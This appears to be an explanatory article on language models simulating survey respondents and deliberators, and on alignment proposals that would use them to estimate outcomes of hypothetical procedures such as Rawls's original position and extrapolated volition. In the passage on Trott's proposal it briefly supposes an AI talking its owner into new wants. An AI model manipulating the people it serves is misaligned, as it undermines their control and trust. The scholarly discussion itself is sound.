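# AI-simulated survey respondents and deliberators as stand-ins for hypothetical procedures

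## What are simulated respondents, and what is a hypothetical procedure?

A simulated respondent is a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted to answer a survey as a described person would. The description may be one line (a retired nurse in Ohio who votes Republican) or a full interview transcript. A simulated deliberator is a model that takes part in a discussion based on such a description. Companies already sell simulated respondents, which answer within minutes at a fraction of the cost of fieldwork. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, remark that these products have arrived far faster than the evidence needed to judge them.

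A hypothetical procedure is a way of reaching a decision that nobody carries out, but whose result its proponents believe has moral or political weight. Philosophers ask, for example, what rules people would choose if none of them knew whether they would be rich or poor. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, would like powerful AI systems to act on the results of such procedures. A few of them propose using simulated people to estimate those results.

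### How a language model answers as somebody

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". The software draws one of the likelier tokens at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

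The text that precedes the answer, called the persona prompt, makes the answer resemble a particular person's. Argyle and colleagues wrote their prompts as short first-person backstories and gave them to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. In one, the speaker was a young, upper-class, conservative white man who was a strong Republican and was about to write down four words to describe typical supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". When the same template described an old, poor, liberal white woman who was a strong Democrat, GPT-3 gave "Liberal", "Young", "Female" and "Poor". Three of those four words repeat her own description, which leaves some doubt about how much GPT-3 was adding to what the researchers had typed in.

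Developers make these models in two stages, and the difference matters for surveys. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which builds such models, describes both stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting how documents continue, including books, news articles, computer code and arguments on web forums. The resulting base model can continue text in the voices of many characters, because predicting the next post in a forum thread requires some representation of who is writing and what that person wants. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and leaves the others in place,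 but they are unsure how complete this account is.

When a base model is given a persona prompt, it continues the prompt as if it were the opening of a document. A post-trained model is usually instructed to answer as someone else, after training that rewarded the replies of one well-informed and well-mannered character, the Assistant. Real survey respondents are often misinformed, hurried or rude, and only a comparison with real people can show whether the Assistant's manners affect the simulated answers. The models in public chatbots are post-trained, as are the two that Suchecki and Florès tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

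### Silicon samples and digital twins

Pollsters study populations, so a single simulated respondent is not much use to them. People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any country, so a model with no persona prompt reflects a skewed mix of views. Argyle and colleagues proposed a remedy called silicon sampling. They took the real participants in large, nationally representative American surveys, wrote a backstory for each one, and had the model answer once per backstory. The resulting silicon sample has the right mix of ages, parties and incomes because it copies a real sample. But the model still produces each answer from a backstory, and the right mix of backstories does not correct errors in those answers.

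Suchecki and Florès drew 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and made one simulated respondent from each person's recorded attributes. They then compared each simulated respondent's answers to 15 attitude questions with the real person's answers.

A digital twin is a simulated respondent that researchers build from one real person's earlier answers to answer new questions as that person would. This is harder than simulating a group, and Argyle and colleagues wrote that their method's ability to match the pattern of a group does not imply an ability to simulate a specific person. Researchers who build twins try to overcome this by giving the model more material about each person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins of 1,052 Americans, built by pasting two-hour interviews of about 6,500 words per person into the prompt. Other researchers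 use long questionnaires. The Twin-2K-500 data set, which *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses, covers more than two thousand people. For each person, 500 questions go into the prompt and researchers hold back another 88 for testing.

The instructions can be plain. One prompt from *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) opens with "You are the Digital Twin of a specific human", instructs the model to treat the person's recorded answers as evidence of behaviour and not as a script, and then gives the person's data. A twin can still give the typical answer for people of that description and miss what this particular person thinks. Suchecki and Florès found roughly this with their shorter profiles.

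### Three procedures that nobody carries out

The best-known hypothetical procedure is the original position, which the American philosopher John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people who must agree on the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the parties know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences, but nothing about their own traits, their social position or their idea of a good life. They choose from a list of conceptions of justice. Rawls argued that they would pick principles that guarantee everyone equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and that allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the worst-off most.

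The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anybody. Rawls's defenders accept this but say the original position was never meant to create obligations. They see it as a thought experiment for working out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to, so anyone who shares those convictions should accept the result. On this view, the conclusion has authority because it follows from the premises, so a wrong guess about what the parties would choose has no authority.

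Extrapolated volition comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what people would want if they also thought faster, had grown up longer together, and were more like the people they wish to be. The website Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* sorts these changes into more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge and self-control. An AI with this goal would act where most people's extrapolated wishes agree, as they presumably do on not being killed, but not on matters like pizza toppings.

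The philosopher Joshua Cohen gave a standard account of ideal deliberation in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). Its central idea, quoted in Peter's *Deliberative democracy*, is a society that justifies its arrangements "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". The participants are free and equal, give each other reasons, and look for a conclusion that all of them can accept on those reasons. If they find none, they vote. Real parliaments and town meetings fall short of this ideal, some by a long way, and it serves as a standard for judging them.

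These procedures do different things to the people in them. Rawls takes knowledge away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties then have the same information and the same motives, so the variety of interests disappears and the choice has a definite answer. Yudkowsky adds knowledge and starts from each person's own wishes. Cohen's ideal is mainly about how people treat one another while they argue.

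Deliberative polls resemble these three hypothetical procedures, but people actually hold them. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers survey a random, representative sample of the public and send its members balanced briefing materials. The members then spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups with trained moderators and questioning experts who disagree with each other. At the end, they answer the original survey again. The lab counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. In one of the more recent polls, described in the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 Americans deliberated in October 2025 about rules for automated decisions, and the organizers compared them with 273 who did not.

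The lab describes the changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become informed. That claim is also hypothetical, but only modestly, because a few hundred people actually changed their minds or kept their views, and the only inference is from that sample to everyone else.

### Why an AI would need to estimate the result

Suppose a developer directs an AI to do whatever people would agree to under fair conditions. No one has actually held such a discussion, so the AI has to estimate its outcome from what it has learned about people.

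In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could start from a complete readout of Fred's brain, or at least an approximate model of Fred's mind, and estimate what Fred would want through a process he described only as "something complicated". A language model with a persona prompt is a very approximate model of a mind in this sense. It takes a description of a person and returns an answer, and a researcher can edit the description so that the person has read the briefing papers or has learned which box holds the diamond. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation to cover how people influence each other, which simulated deliberators could in principle model.

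*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* includes a safeguard as well. Where people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or too contradictory, the AI should not guess; it should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut itself down. That is sensible, but it only works if the AI can tell a good estimate from a bad one. How anyone could tell depends on what the AI is estimating, and there are three possible targets:

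1. **Current opinion:** what people say now, when a survey asks them. A researcher can check a simulation by asking them.
2. **Opinion after deliberation:** what people would say after a real deliberation, with real briefing papers and real fellow citizens. Checking means holding the event, which is slow and expensive but possible.
3. **Idealized agreement:** what people would agree to if they met the conditions of the original position, extrapolated volition or ideal deliberation. Nobody can recruit such people, so no fieldwork can check the answer directly.

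### One question, three targets

In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab ran deliberative polls on AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to give the best user experience, even without informing the user. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of the 393 American participants, weighted to resemble the adult population.

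Before the event, 43.7% of the Americans favoured the proposal and 35.7% opposed it, with the rest in the middle or undecided. After a weekend of briefings, small-group video discussions and sessions with experts, support had fallen to 34.0% and opposition had risen to 51.8%. Participants seem to have objected mainly to the secrecy, because support for using past conversations with the user's knowledge rose over the same weekend, from 67.2% to 74.5%. Support for a version that also let users see and delete their history rose more, from 67.3% to 78.0%.

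So a silicon sample that exactly reproduced current American opinion would have wrongly predicted which side participants would favor after deliberating. Opinion before and after deliberation can differ by even more than this. Republican support for restoring the vote to citizens with felony convictions rose from 35% to 58% at a deliberative poll in June 2023, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023).

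Idealized agreement can only be assessed by argument, so there is no percentage to report. Rawls's parties choose principles, and someone must then work out whether those principles permit the secret use of chat records. A party behind the veil might be a user who confides in a chatbot about an illness, a user who would never notice the practice, or a shareholder in the company. The fear of being the user with the illness counts against secret use. But it is debatable whether chat records fall under the basic liberties that Rawls protects most strongly. If they don't, the benefits of a better service must also be weighed.

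Under extrapolated volition, the question is instead what each person would want if they knew exactly what the company does with old conversations and how often they leak, and saw their own motives clearly. Some supporters would be appalled, and some opponents might discover that they had been objecting to something the company does not do. In ideal deliberation, the company would have to defend secrecy to its users as equals, with reasons they could accept. Users could not accept "You would refuse if we told you" as a reason, but they might be able to accept "Constant notices make the product worse for you."

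The figures from the American weekend show how two days of discussion, with particular briefing papers, changed the views of 393 people. They do not show that these people moved towards the idealized answer, or that more discussion would have moved them further in the same direction. A third day, or a fact that the papers left out, could have moved them back.

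## Who has proposed that simulated people stand in for a procedure, and why?

The most detailed plan for simulating a deliberation comes from Jan Leike, who was leading alignment research at OpenAI when he posted it in March 2023. Leike (2023) called it a proposal for importing society's values and subtitled it *Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models*. He noted that ChatGPT has to respond somehow when a user asks for a racist joke or raises abortion, and that any response reflects somebody's values. At the time, OpenAI employees wrote the content policy, trained the model on it and often disagreed about the details. Leike feared that without a better process, commercial incentives would settle such questions.

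Leike wanted to imitate the mini-public, a small, randomly selected group of citizens who study a question, debate it and reach a decision. Deliberative polls are similar but end in a survey. He estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A society could afford one to write the general principles for an AI system, but not one for each of the millions of cases to which those principles apply.

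### Copying recorded deliberations

Leike's plan has four steps:

1. **Collect questions.** Staff pick out chatbot conversations that turn on values, such as politically sensitive requests and grey areas in the content policy.
2. **Record people deliberating.** The developer hires people from varied backgrounds, who research each question with an AI assistant, discuss it and try to reach a compromise or a decision. Each of them also writes a page or two about their upbringing, politics, firm moral views and formative experiences. Leike prefers this to demographic labels because people with the same labels often disagree.
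3. **Train a model on the recordings.** The developer fine-tunes a language model, which means training it further on a particular kind of material. The model learns to predict what each participant said and did, given that person's background text.
4. **Simulate.** When a new question comes up, copies of the model deliberate, each with a different background text. A vote or a negotiated compromise then turns the discussion into an answer.

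A simulated mini-public is more ambitious than a silicon sample because its members have to look things up, respond to each other and change their minds. They learn to do this from recordings of people deliberating. Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT response that a user could press to object. A simulated mini-public would then debate whether the response was appropriate, and the user could read the transcript or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

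Leike considered three ways to measure success. The standard training score mostly reflects word choice, so it is a poor measure of values. The recorded participants could also rate how well the model represents them. The best but most expensive option is to have a real mini-public take up the same question and compare the two decisions. He wanted some checks of this kind to continue indefinitely, and noted that they only work when the background texts belong to real people who could deliberate. But he also saw an advantage in including people who may not exist and so could not be checked this way, such as an Asian trans man born in Sweden in the 1950s who likes Greg Egan's novels.

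Leike's proposal is less closely tied to extrapolated volition than its subtitle implies. His simulated deliberators represent people's present values, with better information and more discussion. To follow moral progress, the developer would have to wait for real people to change their views and then record them again. Making the simulated people wiser would be faster, but education tends to change people's values, and Leike did not know how to make a simulated person smarter without changing that person's values. He also listed stereotypes in the underlying models as a weakness and thought it was technically hard in 2023 to simulate people changing their minds.

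He also conceded that much depends on how the system combines the simulated opinions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) offers some evidence of this. Its system replaces discussion with a "jury" of small models, each fitted to one person's ratings, which vote on possible answers. In a trial with simulated historical raters, changing either the jury's make-up or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

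In a more recent proposal, a chatbot would consult simulated people while composing its answer. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether there should be mandatory military service. The chatbot picks a suitable population, such as the user's country, asks simulated members what matters to them, and writes an answer that reflects the range of their views.

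Asking millions of simulated people would take far too long, so the researchers worked out how few are enough. In their example, a developer simulates a random sample of 1,000 people, and the chatbot consults ten of them on each question. They prove that such a selection can approximately represent the whole population if people's preferences have a certain shared mathematical structure. Roughly, a like-minded group that makes up 30% of the population is entitled to three of the ten answers, and the more its members agree, the better those answers must suit them. The sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population. But the guarantee weakens as the simulated people differ more from the real ones, and the experiments checked only whether the selected people represented the other simulated people.

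### Simulating a discussion to prepare for a real one

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested one small part of a simulated deliberation. They consider a "digital representative" good enough to take a real person's place in a group decision if the members value the result as highly, on average, as the one they would have reached with that person present. They use this standard rather than how closely the representative copies what the person would have written, because a participant's phrasing may not affect the result, and because small errors in a nearly exact copy can build up over several rounds.

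Their data came from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, who worked in groups of three to five on divisive political questions. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The participants never saw what the others had written, so the process fell well short of a discussion. Jarrett and colleagues simulated only the criticisms. They fine-tuned two models, one with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and one with 30 billion, on data from 1,828 participants and tested them on the other 462.

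When criticisms from the fine-tuned models replaced those of a whole group, predicted approval of the revised statement fell little or not at all. It fell significantly when the models were not fine-tuned. Another model estimated approval by predicting how much each participant would agree with a statement, and the researchers acknowledge that real people's endorsement would be a better test.

In one example, about a wealth tax, the real participant supported some tax but feared that a severe one would drive wealthy people away. The larger fine-tuned model made nearly the same point. However, the prompt contained the participant's earlier opinion, and the participant's own criticism includes the words "as I said earlier", so the model may have done little more than repeat that opinion. The smaller fine-tuned model just agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

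The mediator also tended to disregard unusual criticisms. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism with a simulated one, a model rated the final statements about equally close to the original whether the simulation was good or poor. Judging simulations by outcomes can therefore lead researchers to accept a poor simulation of a dissenter if the procedure would have ignored the real dissenter anyway.

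Jarrett and colleagues want to use digital representatives to test and improve decision procedures before real groups use them, and they say that any improvement found this way needs testing with real people. John Rountree and John Gastil take a similar position in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*. They would use simulation to support human judgment, not replace it.

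Their method needs no special training. A user asks a chatbot to invent ten people with different stakes in an issue, gives it background information, and has it write their discussion. In the essay's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a conversation about mental health in schools, in which a teacher asked whether parents always have a right to know that their child has seen a counsellor, and a principal replied that some students are unsafe at home. The same model wrote every part, and the authors admit that the result is tidier than real conversation.

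Rountree and Gastil develop two uses for simulated discussions. Trainee facilitators could interrupt one and see how the participants react. A health official facing a new virus could produce one within minutes, then send a summary to the affected communities for comment within the first 72 hours. The simulation gives people something concrete to correct, so it can be useful even when parts of it are wrong. At one point Rountree and Gastil go further and suggest that local governments short of money could use simulations to replace advisory mini-publics rather than complement them.

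### Estimating what idealized people would choose

Some proposals rely on hypothetical discussions that real people could not hold. The simplest is in an online post by Oleg Trott, *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*. Trott would give a very capable language model a goal in plain English: do what a certain person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do". The goal refers to the person as they were before superintelligent AI arrived, because Trott thinks alignment is hard mainly when people try to control something that can manipulate them. An AI could talk its owner into wanting something new, but that would not change what the earlier person would have wanted. Trott also expects a more capable model to understand the instruction better.

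One commenter pointed out that Trott had reinvented extrapolated volition for a single person. The model has to supply only the conclusion of one person's reflection, and nobody deliberates. Another commenter objected that a base model only predicts the text that would follow a prompt. If a user asks for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, the most likely continuation is fiction, because nobody has written real ones. Trott replied that such models absorb the knowledge of millions of authors, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, since a model could know a great deal about people and still predict fiction. Post-training helps, but it may also make the answer reflect the Assistant's idea of a thoughtful person more than the views of the person named.

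Other writers start from contractualism, here the view that AI systems should follow principles that people with different values would agree to under fair conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for this approach and suggests choosing principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Getting everyone affected to negotiate each decision is impossible, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems use less demanding approximations, as they think people already do.

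Their ideal is the agreement that rational negotiators would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. One way to score a possible agreement is to multiply together what each person gains from it. If two neighbours would each gain 3 units from one arrangement, it scores 9. An arrangement that gives one 5 and the other 1 scores only 5, although the total gain is the same. The AI chooses a method of deciding instead of looking for the best arrangement directly. The best method is the one with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses.

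Bringing the affected people together to negotiate takes the most effort. "Virtual bargaining", in which the AI models each person's interests and simulates the negotiation, takes less. Applying a rule that people have already settled on takes less still. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 PM and a New Year's Eve party to which all the affected neighbours have agreed. A police officer who doesn't know about the agreement would reasonably enforce the ban. An AI that knows about it and understands the ban's purpose could justify an exception.

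The researchers tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague who can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. When told to reason from rules, four models did much worse on these cases than on the others, which they handled well. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were almost perfect on both halves but wrote the most text. A prompt that let the model choose its method according to the stakes and how unusual the case was came out in between. The researchers wrote the cases and worked out the ideal bargains themselves, without asking real people how they would feel, so the results are about how well the models reason, not how well they predict people.

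The media scholar W. Russell Neuman (2026) proposes a new way to approach Rawls's original position in *Justice After Identity*, an October draft. He argues that real people are bad at this thought experiment. A rich man who imagines not knowing his income has still lived his whole life rich. Critics of Rawls add that people who set aside their race may also set aside what they know about racism. A language model has no income or childhood and loses nothing when taxes rise, but it has learned from the arguments of both rich and poor people. So it might become impartial by taking in many identities, whereas Rawls's parties become impartial by forgetting their own. Neuman calls this the "view from everywhere".

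Neuman's central claim concerns the answers a model gives without a persona prompt. He treats this default judgment as a candidate for the impartial one, so he is not simulating a person. He accepts that the answers could sound fair for other reasons. The model might be averaging the opinions in its training text, or repeating the outlook of educated, English-speaking institutions. Post-training might also have rewarded talk of fairness and inclusion.

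To tell these apart, he proposes giving a model the same dilemma with no identity, with an assigned identity such as employer or worker, and behind a veil of ignorance. Some versions of the veil would specify the odds of becoming each person. Suppose policy A gives nine people in ten an income of 10 and the tenth person 1, while policy B gives everyone 8. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would expect 9.1 under A, and would choose it if only the average mattered. Rawls's priority for the worst-off favours B. If a model's answer stayed the same whatever odds the prompt specified, the model would not be responding to the veil, even if its output praised fairness.

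Other tests use invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes and health. If the model's decision changes when researchers swap in familiar names and keep the numbers the same, it is reacting to the names. Neuman would also make a historically dominant group the poorest in an imaginary society, to see whether the model still protects whoever is worst off. Comparing base models with post-trained ones would help show where any apparent impartiality comes from. Neuman announces data on such comparisons in the draft's abstract but reports no results, so the view from everywhere is still a hypothesis. Even if the tests support it, Neuman wants models only to advise.

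### Why simulate, and what has to be true

Cost is the most obvious reason. Leike calculated in 2023 that a dollar would buy a simulated discussion that would take people tens of hours. Simulation is also faster, which matters in an emergency, and it could cover the contested questions a chatbot receives, which outnumber the citizens willing to debate them in any country. Leike adds that a simulation could consider private information that people would not share with a group of strangers. It can also run again from the beginning with different participants or a different voting rule, whereas real people would remember the first discussion.

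For idealized agreement, which nobody could convene at any price, simulation offers an alternative to working out the result by argument alone.

Most of these writers want people to keep control of important decisions, but even advice must be accurate to be useful. Each proposal depends on a different factual assumption.

| Proposal | What it estimates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mini-publics (Leike) | The decision of a real mini-public | A model trained on recorded deliberations reaches the decisions real groups would reach on new questions, including where discussion changes people's minds |
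| Simulated people consulted by a chatbot (Kraiczy and colleagues) | The range of views in a population | Simulated people hold views close to those of the people they represent, including unusual views |
| Digital representatives (Jarrett and colleagues) | The group's result with an absent member present | Real members would value the result as highly as one reached with the real person |
| Deliberation simulations (Rountree and Gastil) | The arguments and objections a discussion would raise | The transcript contains most of the points that matter to the people affected |
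| One person's considered wishes (Trott's post) | What someone would want after careful thought | A model can work out a conclusion the person never reached, without substituting a typical or fictional one |
| Virtual bargaining (Levine and colleagues) | The agreement of ideal negotiators | The model knows what each affected person stands to gain or lose, and what they would accept in exchange |
| The view from everywhere (Neuman) | An impartial choice of principles | The model's default judgments respond to people's circumstances and not to group names, and do not merely repeat a dominant outlook or the lessons of post-training |

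## How is a silicon sample made, and where does it match real people?

Most of these assumptions rest on a simpler one, that a model given a description of a person can answer an ordinary survey question much as such people do. A model that can't do this is unlikely to simulate their deliberations well. Researchers have tested this ability more than any other because pollsters have already asked real people the same questions.

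### From census records to a percentage

One of the more elaborate silicon samples comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and therefore gains if simulations do badly. Its researchers say they were trying to give the method its best chance, and they published the full prompt. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe five steps:

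1. **Draw the profiles.** They sampled 1,000 adult citizens from the records of the American Community Survey, a large government survey that covers age, sex, race, education, income and place of residence.
2. **Fill in the politics.** Those records contain no political views. The researchers fitted statistical models to about 15,000 of Verasight's own interviews and used them to give each profile a likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, financial outlook and news source.
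3. **Write the persona prompt and ask.** The prompt presents the profile as the record of an earlier interview. One profile is a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina, with a high school diploma or less and an income under $25,000, who calls himself independent and very liberal and did not vote in 2024. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then has to answer 16 questions as this man, after reasoning about how his politics, background and news habits would affect his views.
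4. **Record the answer probabilities.** The model gives every option a probability, such as 65% for approving of the president, 30% for disapproving and 5% for "don't know".
5. **Weight and add up.** The researchers adjust how much each profile counts until the sample matches the population, then average the probabilities.

Step 4 can change the result substantially. If 100 profiles each have a 65% chance of approving, averaging those chances gives 65% approval, but recording only each profile's most likely answer gives 100%.

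Weighting works as it does in an ordinary poll. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, and that 70% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support a policy. Support in the raw sample is 58%. Weighting makes each graduate count for less and each non-graduate for more, which lowers support to 52%.

Other researchers ask the model the same question many times and have it choose a single answer each time. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 answer 30 times for each of 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Asking a few questions at a time, each batch in a fresh session, cost about $600 for some 60,000 completed questionnaires. Putting all the questions in one prompt cost half as much and was no less accurate.

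At these prices, researchers can afford to simulate many people, but when Morris and colleagues went from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 percentage points to 6.7. In a real poll, a larger sample reduces the error from reaching unusual people by chance. The errors in the simulation came from the language model and the guessed political views, which affected the additional profiles too.

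### Three scores

A silicon sample can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose ten people say whether their city should ban cars from its centre. Five support the ban, two are unsure and three oppose it. Each of them has a simulated counterpart, with these results:

| Real answer | Simulated: support | Simulated: unsure | Simulated: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support (5 people) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
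| Unsure (2 people) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Oppose (3 people) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The **error in the overall percentage** is zero for support, because half of the real people and half of the simulated ones support the ban. Verasight averages the errors on all the options, which here are 0, 20 and 20 points, giving about 13.

Total variation distance is a common measure of the distance between two answer distributions. It adds up the differences on all the options and halves the sum, which in the example gives ½ × (0 + 20 + 20) = 20 points. Imam (2026) explains in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* that this is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Here, two of the ten simulated people would have to switch from "oppose" to "unsure".

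**Accuracy for the individual.** Of the ten people, three supporters and two opponents have a counterpart who gives the same answer, so accuracy is 50%. Someone who knew only that support was the most common answer could also get 50% by guessing "support" for everyone.

That guess is a useful lower benchmark for individual accuracy. The upper benchmark is how often people give the same answer when asked again, since nobody is perfectly consistent. For overall percentages, the benchmark is a second real poll, because two random samples of 1,000 people rarely agree exactly.

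### GPT-3 and the American voter

The first substantial evidence came from GPT-3, a primitive model by today's standards. Argyle and colleagues had it complete a sentence about how each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, had voted. In its completions, the Republican Mitt Romney won 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the real participants. Donald Trump's share was 43.2% in the completions and 47.7% among participants in 2016, then 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020. The error was largest for 2020, the only one of the three elections held after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

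GPT-3 also guessed most individual voters' choices correctly. However, the backstories included each person's party and ideology, which would be enough for most Americans to guess a neighbour's vote. GPT-3 did poorly on independents who lean towards neither party, for whom the backstory was least informative.

The researchers mixed GPT-3's four-word descriptions of party supporters with descriptions written by people and showed them to 2,873 readers. The readers judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human-written. The researchers also checked whether opinions and characteristics went together in the simulated answers as they do in real ones. They gave GPT-3 a person's answers to 11 questions and had it produce the twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the links between questions differed from the human data by an average of 0.026.

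These results were striking for a program not built to simulate voters. But they all concerned American politics, which people discuss online more than almost any other subject, and Argyle and colleagues limited their claims to that domain.

### Two-hour interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to match individuals, which Argyle and colleagues had not. They used two-hour interviews in which an AI voice interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their life stories, families, work and views. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test, several games for real money and five psychology experiments. They repeated all of these two weeks later.

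The current version of the paper uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each participant. The table shows how often different methods matched the participant's own answers to 150 survey questions.

| Method | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
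| Simulation from answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic simulation, which most closely resembles an ordinary silicon sample, barely beat the lazy guess. The simulation that combined the interview and the survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the lazy guess and the participants' own consistency. That is an achievement, since the model had not seen anyone's answers to the questions it had to predict.

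Other papers often cite an earlier result from this project, that interview-based simulations reached 85% of the participants' own consistency. This figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the participants' second set of answers. It sounds better than it is, because the lazy guess scores 75% by the same calculation in the current data.

Some of the improvement comes from finding answers in the transcript. Participants had directly answered about one question in ten during the interview, even though the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with it. Answers to about four in ten more could be inferred from what participants said. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Much of the two-hour interview was unnecessary, since removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered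 accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The interviews did not help with the money games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations from the interview and survey data missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everybody. Park and colleagues suggest that what people say about themselves may not show how they act when their own money is at stake.

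A long questionnaire costs less than an interview, but it may not give a language model enough information to predict a person's other answers well. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey taken after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Language models were given five demographic facts about each participant, the participant's answers to 28 questions and the national results, and had to predict the participant's answers to 14 other questions. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a simple baseline guess. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, reached 58.3% after training on the answers of about 960 other participants.

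Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The language models averaged 67% on which party would do most to improve welfare, an answer that follows closely from party loyalty, but only 23% on where a person stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. The Taiwan question had an 11-point scale, which made an exact match harder, but the random forest reached 56% using the same information about each person. The participants' other answers evidently contained information about their position that the language models failed to use.

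*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) applies a stricter test by building each simulated respondent from a Dutch survey panel member's answers before 2023 and comparing its answers with those the person gave later. The paper recommends such simulations mainly for tasks like designing surveys. Gupta (2026) reported in the *Science News* article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they copy.

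### Predicting the results of experiments

Many uses of simulation depend on predicting how people's answers would change after they read or heard something. Survey experiments measure this change directly. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and show one a message and the other a neutral text or nothing. The difference between the two groups' answers is called the treatment effect.

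*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such predictions, covering 70 experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. GPT-4 answered as a range of described Americans under each condition, and the difference between conditions was the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In an earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), the correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. GPT-4 could not have read about the unpublished studies, so memory does not explain the result.

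A high correlation means the model ranks effects well, but it can still get their size wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true figure. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes a similar error in GPT-4, whose predicted effects were around twice the real size. He adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

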